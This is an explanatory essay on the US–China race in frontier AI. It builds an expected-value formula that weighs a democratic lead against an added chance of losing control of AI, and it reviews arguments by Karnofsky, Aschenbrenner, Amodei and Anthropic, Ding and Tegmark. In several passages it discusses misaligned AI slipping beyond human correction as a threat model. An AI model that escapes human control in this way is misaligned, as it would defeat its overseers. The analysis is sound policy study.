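# Does it matter which country leads in advanced AI?

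## The question and a simple way to calculate the answer

A company or government developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in a democracy can make its systems more capable, or it can hold back for the sake of safety while a rival in an authoritarian state carries on. Many people who think advanced AI is dangerous still favour pushing forward, because they believe someone will build it anyway and would rather a democracy had it first. Critics reply that the technology is dangerous whoever has it, and that hurrying makes it more so. The debate is mostly about the United States and China, because their companies are at or near the frontier.

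Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many authors also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that no human institution can correct or stop misaligned AI any longer.

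A country's lead is the time by which its best AI is ahead of another country's, usually a few months. Some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals. It could then bring about lock-in, where one set of rulers or values becomes practically impossible to replace. If they are right, a lead of a few months when superintelligence is first reached could determine who governs for a very long time.

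As of December 2026, American companies lead in advanced AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compared models on difficult tasks in fields such as chip design and law, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 outperformed all the others. The same two models top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

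### The competition frame and the caution frame

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the two outlooks behind the debate in his 2021 Cold Takes essay *How to make the best of the most important century?* In what he called the competition frame, it matters most who first builds AI that could automate scientific and technological progress, because that country's government, and the people and organisations leading the field, would make many of the crucial decisions about what follows. In the caution frame, it matters most how carefully such AI is built, because the worst outcomes would come from rushed or reckless development in any country.

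The competition and caution frames lead to opposite advice. People in the competition frame often want to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries and tend to accept adversarial relations with more authoritarian ones. People in the caution frame want to discourage governments and investors from putting large sums into AI research, and want the major powers to trust each other more. Each group can therefore see the other's programme as harmful.

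Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition by default. Helping the good side beat the bad side is more stirring than avoiding an impersonal disaster that would hit everyone, and people tend to be overconfident about who the good side is. Speeding up a favoured country or company is also lucrative and exciting, while misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. American official language has since come to emphasise competition, as he feared. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

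These reasons to suspect a bias do not show that the competition frame is wrong, and Karnofsky himself put "serious weight on both frames". He also pointed out that either frame can support the other's usual advice. Someone who cares only about caution might still want to move fast now, so that one country gains a lead clear enough to let it slow down later and work on alignment, the problem of building AI that does not pursue unintended goals. So knowing which frame a person favors helps little. The disagreement is about particular quantities, which people in either camp can estimate.

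### Three separate claims

The argument for pressing on because of a rival contains three claims:

- A democratic lead is better than an authoritarian one.
- The advance under discussion makes a democratic lead more likely.
- The gain is worth the danger that the advance adds.

People often treat these claims as one, moving directly from the evils of an authoritarian lead to the need to move quickly. But a person can accept any of them and reject the others.

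The claim that a democratic lead is better is a judgement about governments and what they would do with great power. It is less settled than it sounds. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online forum post, complains that prominent advocates treat the superiority of American over Chinese AGI as an axiom, and asks whether anyone has written a justification. Even if the judgement is right, we can't learn anything from it about a particular training run or data centre.

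An advance may not make the better lead more likely, because a rival may copy it or speed up in response, leaving the order of the countries unchanged. The amount at stake also varies enormously between decisions. According to one reply in the same forum discussion, people very rarely choose between AGI in America and AGI in China, and a more realistic choice is between China reaching AGI six to twelve months after the United States and China reaching it three to six months after.

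Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* works through an even smaller case. It starts from America having ten times as much compute as China, meaning the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI. It estimates that safety legislation would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. An American developer that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times bigger. Someone who thinks an American lead is enormously important could accept that estimate and conclude that safety rules of this kind would barely reduce the lead.

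Finally, the gain may be real but may not justify the added danger. That depends on how much better a democratic lead is, how much more likely the advance makes it, and how much danger the advance adds.

### The formula

A short calculation puts these sizes together. Let *q* be the chance that the democracy leads when the decisive systems arrive, and *m* the chance of loss of control. Give loss of control the value 0. Let *vD* be the value of the future if humans keep control and the democracy leads, and *vA* its value if humans keep control and the authoritarian state leads. The expected value of the future is then

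(1 − *m*) × [*q* · *vD* + (1 − *q*) · *vA*]

The term in square brackets is the average value of a controlled outcome, weighted by how likely each country is to lead. The factor in front is the probability that the outcome is controlled.

Now suppose an advance raises *q* by an amount *dq* and also raises the chance of loss of control. The break-even risk is the largest added chance of loss of control at which the advance is still worth making for the sake of who leads. To find it, set the expected value after the advance equal to the expected value before it, and solve for the added risk. The result is

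(1 − *m*) · *dq* · (*vD* − *vA*) / [(*q* + *dq*) · *vD* + (1 − *q* − *dq*) · *vA*]

The calculation covers all three claims. The difference *vD* − *vA* measures how much better a democratic lead is, *dq* measures how much more likely the advance makes one, and the break-even risk is the most added danger that anyone should accept.

For example, a democracy might have a 70% chance of leading (*q* = 0.7), which an advance would raise to 80% (*dq* = 0.1). We value loss of control at 0, a controlled democratic outcome at 1 (*vD* = 1), and a controlled authoritarian outcome at half as much, and we assume a 20% chance of loss of control. Before the advance, the average controlled outcome is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. After the advance, the average controlled outcome is worth 0.9, and the expected value would be 0.72 if the chance of loss of control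 stayed at 20%. The expected value falls back to 0.68 if that chance rises to about 24.4%. The break-even risk is therefore about 4.4 percentage points, and the advance is worth making only if it adds less danger than that.

The table gives the answer for other assumptions, with *q*, *dq* and *vD* as before.

| Chance of loss of control before the advance (*m*) | Value of a controlled authoritarian outcome (*vA*) | Break-even risk, in percentage points |
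|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

If *dq* is zero, the break-even risk is zero in every row. All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *q*, *m* or *dq*, and the values are moral judgements. The exercise can show which disagreements change the answer, and by how much.

### What moves the answer

The added risk worth accepting depends most on the value assigned to an authoritarian outcome. Someone who thinks life under a Chinese-led order would be nine tenths as good as under an American-led one should refuse even one percentage point of added danger in exchange for this advance. Someone who thinks it would be as bad as loss of control should accept ten. At *vA* = −1, the authoritarian outcome is as much worse than extinction as the democratic outcome is better. That belief is extreme but not absurd, and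 it justifies very large risks. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst transition, below even a scramble between hostile powers in which a totalitarian regime might entrench itself permanently. He added in a footnote that the ranking could reverse if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to choose *vA*. This game-theory paper models two states and gives a safe win the value 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (winner takes all), and *C* is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, which may exceed 1. If a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W* and catastrophe is worth −*C*, rescaling so that catastrophe is 0 and a state's own safe win is 1 gives *vA* = (1 − *W* + *C*) / (1 + *C*). For a state that sees the race as winner-takes-all,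 *vA* is 0.5 if it puts *C* at 1 and 0.9 if it puts *C* at 9. A state can therefore have a high *vA* without any warmth towards its rival, because it believes that loss of control would be far worse than defeat.

Specialists disagree most openly about the starting danger, *m*. Karnofsky reports an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, that asked how likely it was that failures of alignment would drastically reduce the value of the future. Answers ranged from less than 5% to more than 95%, with nearly everything in between. Roussel and colleagues use 15% for a state that races, citing surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster on this scale. They acknowledge that the studies behind the figure are very uncertain.

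With *vA* at 0.5, the break-even risk is about 5.3 percentage points if the starting danger is 5%, and about 0.3 points if it is 95%. The leader's identity matters only in futures where humans keep control, so a higher starting danger leaves less to gain by changing the leader.

Pessimists about alignment need not oppose the advance, because the break-even risk, as a share of the remaining chance of control, is about one eighteenth for everyone, whatever *m* is. A person who thinks humans have only a 5% chance of keeping control, and that nothing anyone does will change it, should expect haste to add almost no danger, because nearly all the danger is there already. The pessimists whom Karnofsky describes believe instead that alignment is solvable only with a great deal of time and no race, so that haste would destroy a large part of the remaining chance. How strongly the danger responds to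 speed should therefore matter more in deciding between the optimist and the pessimist than their estimates of the danger itself.

An advance could even lower *m*, if it gave the democracy a longer lead and the democracy actually spent the extra time on safety. Anyone who preferred a democratic lead would then have two reasons to make the advance. Karnofsky had this case in mind when he said that caution could be a reason for haste.

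The last quantity is *dq*, and when it is small, the break-even risk is small too. Suppose that dropping the safety rules in the Astral Codex Ten example raised the chance of a democratic lead by half a percentage point, from 70% to 70.5%. With *m* at 0.2 and *vA* at 0.5, the break-even risk is about 0.2 percentage points. Rules that reduced the chance of loss of control by more than that would be worth keeping, even for someone who thought an authoritarian outcome only half as good as a democratic one.

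### When the danger differs by country

The formula has a single *m*, as if loss of control were equally likely whoever led. It may not be. Write *mD* for the chance of loss of control if the democracy leads and *mA* for the chance if the authoritarian state leads. The expected value becomes

*q* · (1 − *mD*) · *vD* + (1 − *q*) · (1 − *mA*) · *vA*

Which country leads can now matter even to someone who is indifferent between the two governments. If *vD* and *vA* both equal 1, *mD* is 15%, *mA* is 25% and *q* is 0.7, the overall chance of loss of control is 18%. Raising *q* to 0.8 lowers it to 17%. An advance with that effect is worth making as long as it adds less than one percentage point to that risk in each country. If the democracy's developers are more reckless, the same calculation makes it better for the other country to lead.

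Differences in safety can also outweigh differences in values. Suppose a controlled authoritarian outcome is worth 0.9, but the chance of losing control is 30% under a democratic lead and 20% under an authoritarian one. A democratic lead is then worth 0.70 and an authoritarian lead 0.72, so someone with those beliefs should slightly prefer an authoritarian lead, even if they are firmly committed to democracy.

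A reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggests asking whether a country's AI companies are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence before asking what the country's leaders would do with one. The first question is about laboratories and regulators, so comparing constitutions will not answer it.

### Limits of the formula

The formula treats leading as all or nothing, but real leads are measured in months. Using it requires an estimate of how likely a lead of a given length is to let a country decide what happens, and that estimate is disputed. If a three-month lead and a nine-month lead give the leader the same power over the outcome, the extra six months make no difference. The formula also leaves out what happens after one country has led. A country that develops advanced AI second can lose control of it too, so a careful leader removes the danger only if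 it can also prevent or correct the mistakes of those behind it. An estimate of *m* has to include those mistakes.

Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may overtake, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The calculation represents the chance that the rival leads as 1 − *q* and loss of control as *m*, but it has no term for war. War belongs in it because they expect a race to push states towards automated nuclear decisions and to create uncertainty and fear about the balance of power. The simplest fix is to let *m* include ruinous war as well as loss of control. The 4.4 points in the worked example then have to cover both.

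The formula stops giving sensible answers when *vA* is very low. With the numbers above, if *vA* falls below about −2.3, the average controlled outcome before the advance is already worse than loss of control, so no added danger could make the advance a mistake. Below −4, the average controlled outcome is worse than loss of control even after the advance, so by the formula loss of control would be the better outcome to hope for. Anyone who reaches that result should recheck how they chose the values before acting on it.

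The formula is also written from the point of view of the whole world, and a government may calculate differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players who both suffer the catastrophe whichever of them causes it. Waiting therefore does not protect a player, and the catastrophe cancels out when each player compares going first with going second. Only the advantage of being first remains, so the players race however large the catastrophe is. In the formula, the added danger does not cancel out, because it counts against the advance regardless of who bears it.

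Roussel and colleagues reach a different result with their two states. Each can race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause and take maximum precautions. If they assume a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing becomes the better choice for a state even if its rival keeps racing. How bad it must be differs between the frontrunner and the laggard, and states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a mutual pause appears limited at present. Much of the difference between the two papers depends on whether one state's restraint can lower the total danger while the other keeps racing. If it cannot, an advance adds almost nothing to *m*, and under the formula, too, making the advance is the better choice whenever *vD* is greater than *vA* and *dq* is more than zero.

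Rivals also react, so the estimates of *dq* and the added danger must both include the effects of that reaction. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a payoff table with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. They reject this model, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If an advance provokes an equal advance by the rival, *q* doesn't change, and any danger the two efforts add has no offsetting benefit.

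The calculation also leaves out the possibility of an agreement between the rivals. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* (2026), another forum post, grants that carefully chosen numbers can support a "sloppy" argument for racing "absent coordination", but it describes such a race as deeply regrettable and calls for people to look for a way out. Whether the rivals can coordinate can matter more than the advance. In the worked example, an agreement that halved the chance of loss of control to 10% and left *q* at 0.7 would give an expected value of 0.765, compared with 0.72 for an advance that added no danger. If making the advance would spoil the agreement and add two percentage points to the chance of loss of control, holding back would be the better bet once the agreement had about a 26% chance of happening.

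## The case for keeping democracies ahead

Many of the people who most want democracies to lead in AI agree that the technology is dangerous. They think an authoritarian lead could become permanent, which means a very low *vA* in the formula. They also think a long democratic lead would lower *m*, the chance of loss of control, because the leader could slow down at the riskiest moments without losing its lead. If both beliefs are right, the work of keeping a democracy ahead largely overlaps with the work of building AI carefully.

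### From Aschenbrenner to Anthropic

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, made the case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. His main example was the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's.

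He expected China to become a serious competitor because he thought it could make adequate AI chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. Almost two years later, a forum post titled *How did Leo do?* graded his forecasts. One commenter thought he had done well overall, except perhaps on the race with China, which was central to his thesis.

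Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He thought it was fanciful to expect a treaty before then, because either side could gain a decisive strategic advantage by secretly breaking it.

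In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI could do. He saw no strong reason to believe that AI would favour democracy by itself, so he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI and uses it to set terms for everyone else. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build larger systems quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that its adversaries would eventually be better off accepting this offer than resisting a stronger opponent. According to Max Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion*, which attacks the idea, the RAND Corporation also uses the word "entente".

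Amodei's bargain would require Beijing to concede more than Aschenbrenner's. Under Aschenbrenner's, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could accept a promise of non-interference and go on governing as it likes. Amodei wants the democratic lead to help prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, and he hopes that uncensored information and AI tools for dissidents will move those countries towards democracy. A ruling party has little reason to accept terms that it expects to end its rule, so democracies would probably need a larger advantage for Amodei's version to succeed.

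In the first days of his second term, Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for America to retain its dominance in AI and directed officials to write an action plan. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, declares a race for "global dominance" in AI. Trump's statement in the plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*). The administration's reasons are mainly prosperity, military strength and the power to set global standards, which it expects to go to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri pointed out a tension between calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. An entente needs willing members,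 and foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and in May Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper that describes two possible versions of that year. In the one Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces, sells cheap systems abroad, and gains ground without having the best model. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so the world Anthropic fears looks much like a continuation of the present gap.

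To lengthen the lead, Anthropic wants the US government to tighten export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. It also wants the government to promote American AI overseas and to punish Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

### Why being first might matter so much

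A dictator needs people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. Amodei thinks this has always limited repression, because there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. AI could do much of their work instead. A system that read a country's electronic communications could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly, and armed drones could follow them. Aschenbrenner adds that a ruler could program robotic soldiers and police to obey one person, which would remove the danger of a coup or an uprising. Past dictatorships all ended, but he fears that superintelligence could make one permanent.

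If AI could make a tyranny permanent by making its officials unnecessary, that would lower *vA* a great deal. People can recover from forty years of tyranny, but one that never ended would affect every later generation. The evidence so far concerns much weaker tools, such as the facial recognition and communications surveillance that Anthropic describes in Xinjiang, China. Those tools extended what officials could do but did not replace them, so the claim about permanent rule remains a forecast.

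Aschenbrenner supports democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", so his case does not depend on Americans having better values. He trusts institutions that let people experiment, compete and correct mistakes. An authoritarian lead could therefore be disastrous even if the ruling party meant well, because nobody outside it could make it change course.

Being first matters more if the first country can stay first. AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code in January 2026, and Amodei thought that within one or two years a generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself. A country that reached this point early could use each generation to develop a better one sooner than its rival, and its lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Anthropic expects more compute to strengthen this effect by allowing more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

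The value of a lead depends heavily on how strong the feedback is. If a century of military progress took ten years, a seven-month lead would be worth about six years of progress at the old rate, well short of the gap in the Gulf War. For a lead of months to be decisive, progress at the critical time would have to be even faster. Aschenbrenner considers this plausible. He thinks a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it, and that the more advanced systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons.

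Amodei doubts that a country that fell behind in AI could defend itself by other means. He thinks drones can counter enemy drones, and cyberdefence can keep up with cyberattack, only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. He does not trust nuclear deterrence either, because powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. A takeover that relied on surveillance and propaganda might also never produce a moment at which threatening nuclear war made sense.

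Amodei concludes that an authoritarian country must not be the first to have AI that builds better AI. The need for defence does not justify this conclusion on its own, because a democracy could protect itself with AI as good as its rival's. Runaway improvement would justify it, because equality between the two sides would then be unstable.

Amodei also objects to a stable balance of power. He imagines a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which no power can defeat the others but each can repress its own population indefinitely. A democratic lead would help people living under such governments only if the leading coalition used its power to restrain those governments. Amodei wants the coalition to do this, but it would again be difficult to offer terms that a ruling party would accept.

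### A long lead as time for safety

A lead also gives developers time to work on safety, a benefit that has little to do with a country's form of government. A developer whose nearest rival is far behind can stop to test a system, or move compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. Aschenbrenner thinks that developers might have to delay for six months during the most rapid progress, and that a country with a two-month lead would never dare to do so. Amodei similarly describes a "buffer" that democracies could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

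Anthropic applies the argument to two scenarios. In one, Chinese laboratories are close behind, so companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. In the other, a lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve that pressure. A country that took Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would still be 18 months ahead if it started with a 24-month lead, six months ahead with a 12-month lead, and one month ahead with the recent average lead of seven months.

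In the worked example, raising the chance of a democratic lead to 80% lifted the expected value from 0.68 to 0.72, with the chance of loss of control held at 20%. Suppose that export controls had that effect, and that the democracy also used the extra time to slow down and cut the chance of loss of control to 15%. The expected value would then be 0.765, and more than half the gain would come from the lower chance of loss of control. Much of the case therefore depends on whether the leader would actually slow down.

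American companies also compete with one another, and delaying China would not ease that competition. Amodei argues that democracies can manage their own companies' race through industry standards and a common legal framework. He acknowledges that American policymakers have largely rejected the chip controls and regulation he has proposed, which he blames on the enormous sums of money at stake. Without a common framework, American companies may use up the national lead by racing one another. The safety argument also favours a long lead for any country that would use the time well, so it supports a democratic lead only if democracies are more likely to do that. Anthropic says they are, pointing to weaker safety practices at Chinese laboratories.

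Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He criticised Anthropic's paper in a May 2026 newsletter post, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competing teams can raise or lower the danger, depending on how capable they are. That result concerns the number of competitors, so it only indirectly supports his doubt about a large lead. His more direct objection is that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, particularly if checks built into chips turned out to be a good way to verify an agreement.

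Anthropic expects China to engage most productively on safety when America is far ahead. Aschenbrenner supports a similar view with the history of nuclear weapons, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for commitments not to build bombs. But this precedent is a poor match for two leading powers, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that had no nuclear weapons and let the Soviet Union and China keep theirs.

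### Whom Amodei fears, and the limits he wants

Amodei does not treat democratic governments as safe owners of powerful AI. In January 2026 he ranked the actors he feared might use it to seize or entrench power, considering their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression:

1. The CCP, because China is second in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
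2. Democracies that are competitive in AI.
3. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres, which their governments could seize.
4. AI companies, including his own.

Democracies come second because they also rely on a protection that AI weakens. A government that wants to turn its army or intelligence services on its own citizens normally needs many people to cooperate, but with AI tools it would need very few. Amodei adds that some democracies are already letting their safeguards erode. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also attack the body. He still supports arming them because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have the same tools.

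His general rule is that a democracy may use AI for national defence except in ways that would make it more like its autocratic adversaries. He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate, but existing US law might not prevent them. He argues that the government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI would make it practical to transcribe them all and work out most citizens' loyalties. He would therefore support new civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment.

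He is less absolute about fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. He worries mainly that a handful of people could direct a drone army without anyone else's consent. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly. He also wants an international taboo against the worst uses of powerful AI, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity.

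These limits are part of the argument for a democratic lead, because *vD* depends on them. If a democratic government used its advantage to rule without consent, the gap between *vD* and *vA* would shrink, and securing the lead would justify less risk. Amodei supports arming democracies now, although most of the protections he asks for are still proposals.

### A lead does not require maximum speed

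A country can lengthen its lead by developing AI faster or by slowing its rival. Faster development raises the chance of leading but may also raise the chance of losing control, so it has to pass the break-even test. Export controls can raise the chance of leading without making American systems more powerful. They may add other dangers, such as greater hostility between the countries, but they do not force American developers to hurry. So someone could consistently support strict export controls and oppose the next large training run.

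Amodei thinks it is untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian states would continue if democratic companies stopped. He thinks a "slight moderation" is possible, in which chip controls delay autocracies by a few years and democracies use part of that time for safety. Democracies would still have to move fast enough to win comfortably, so this is a case for modest restraint by a country that stays ahead.

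By June 2026, Dario Amodei wanted governments to be able to enforce some restraint on AI developers. Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) summarises the proposal in Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside assessors would test models above a certain compute threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei explains that Anthropic had earlier settled for transparency rules because laws written in advance might have missed the real dangers. He still wanted democracies to stay ahead, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported the same month that he was calling for tighter chip controls and a democratic coalition with shared supply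 chains.

The Trump administration's plan is closer to an argument for speed. The text that CNAS reproduces calls for the United States to innovate faster than its competitors, dismantle unnecessary regulation, and steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. The plan also includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests for national security risks. But the administration differs from Amodei, who sees a lead as an opportunity to regulate, in treating regulation mainly as an obstacle. If the Astral Codex Ten estimate is right that safety rules add only 1 to 2% to the cost of training, a government could adopt many of them and keep most of its lead.

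### Ding's objections and the reply

Ding accuses Anthropic of using short forecasts to create a sense of emergency. In January 2025, Amodei warned of transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic moved the date to 2028 in a May 2026 paper. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away and noted that he had made the same estimate in October 2024, which also supports Ding's criticism.

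Anthropic's wording can be read more generously, since the company says it expects transformative AI to *have arrived* by 2028, which allows for arrival in 2026 or 2027. AI has also kept improving. Amodei observed in January 2026 that in three years it had gone from struggling with primary school arithmetic to making headway on unsolved mathematical problems. If the forecast slips by a year or two, the critical period will come later, but there is still reason to prepare for it. If the delay were ten years or more, the policy might have to change.

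Ding thinks a delay of that length is likely before AI transforms national power, even if the technology itself arrives soon. Anthropic claims that a regime could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". But Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies (those that eventually affect most of the economy, such as electricity) and found that they spread slowly. Electrification took decades to transform armed forces, and it did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics, and less through eye-catching weapons. He adds that Anthropic's source for its claim about weeks is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks observers have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

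The pace of AI adoption affects whether export controls are worthwhile. Ding warns that the controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips and build supply chains that America can no longer restrict. These effects will come too late to matter much if AI determines the balance of power within two or three years. But if it takes ten years, China will have time to build its own industry, and the controls may do more harm than good.

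The obvious reply is that earlier technologies did not improve themselves. Electric motors could not design better motors or work out how an army should reorganise around them, but sufficiently advanced AI might do both. Ding concedes that self-improving AI could break the pattern, but he points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding argues that an entire army or economy would need far longer to make such changes. A reader of the newsletter complained that, apart from one sentence, Ding had dismissed the possibility that AI might improve itself very quickly.

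Ding's example shows that people were still a bottleneck at that stage of AI development, but not that they will remain one, because the reply concerns systems that need much less supervision. Whether his historical evidence applies also depends on what the AI is used for. An army needs factories, training and new procedures before it can use a million drones, while software for finding security flaws can be useful almost immediately. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

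Anthropic asks what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first and the CCP had been able to use it against American infrastructure. Ding grants that this worry has some validity, because Chinese rules might require companies to report software flaws to the government. But he finds the rules ambiguous and is not sure that AI will help attackers more than defenders. The Firefox result is an example of fast defence, so it supports Anthropic's claim about speed more than its fear of attacks.

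Even rapid progress would not make Anthropic's bad scenario inevitable. In that scenario, China gains the advantage with slightly weaker models because it adopts them faster, but Ding disputes that China is good at adoption. China has large cloud computing companies, yet its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If the same pattern held for AI, the United States would still be ahead in using AI across its economy, even if Chinese models were nearly as good.

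Ding also rejects the choice between a world under democratic AI and one under authoritarian AI. He argues that a China that keeps pace in AI need not spread repression around the world, just as the internet did not bring democracy to China, Russia or Iran. AI products are also not purely national. The American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and it previously offered a version of a DeepSeek model that had been further trained to remove the censorship. The DeepSeek model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. In such cases, a model's country of origin does not determine which values users will find in it.

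Mixed supply chains do not entirely undermine the entente strategy, though. Export controls are possible because Chinese developers depend on American and allied chips. Ding's examples weaken the claim that whoever builds the best model will determine its users' politics. They are weaker evidence against the fear that a government with exclusive control of a much stronger model could use it for repression or war. Perplexity could change the DeepSeek model only because DeepSeek had published it.

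### The interests behind the argument

Anthropic has a financial interest in this debate because it sells frontier AI, and the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors and help American companies sell abroad. Critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder, and others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with the data company Palantir. Anthropic has also made its case to Congress, including in Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025). Aschenbrenner had a financial interest too. Lawfare reported in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

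Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier AI company to refuse service to businesses anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China and other restricted regions. Giving up that revenue is some evidence that its leaders believe what they say about the CCP, although the policy also helps keep its models away from competitors. Their forecasts could still be wrong even if they are sincere. Outsiders can check Anthropic's figures on chips and published models, but its expectations about self-improving AI rest partly on what its staff see inside the company. Ding worries that too few independent experts are checking its claims, since many of those best qualified to criticise the company now work for it or hope to.

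## The case that a race defeats itself whichever country wins

The entente strategy assumes that whoever wins the race to powerful AI will control what it has built. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, rejected that assumption in *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay on what he calls the AGI entente delusion. He thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He therefore calls the race to AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser.

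### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark points out that forecasts of AGI have shortened from decades to years, while alignment has proved harder than many researchers expected. He argues that most alignment work trains language models not to say harmful things, which differs from training them not to want harmful things. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. One reader offered a plan, and Tegmark replied that it contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk, such as regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The reader thought this standard too strict and preferred to combine several imperfect safeguards.

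If Tegmark is right, *m*, the chance of loss of control, is close to 100% whichever country leads. A country that holds back then gives up almost nothing, even if its rival carries on, because the rival's victory would end in the same catastrophe. But this holds only if *m* is very high. Humans have an 80% chance of keeping control if *m* is 20%, and a 5% chance if *m* is 95%, so the leader's identity matters sixteen times as much in the first case.

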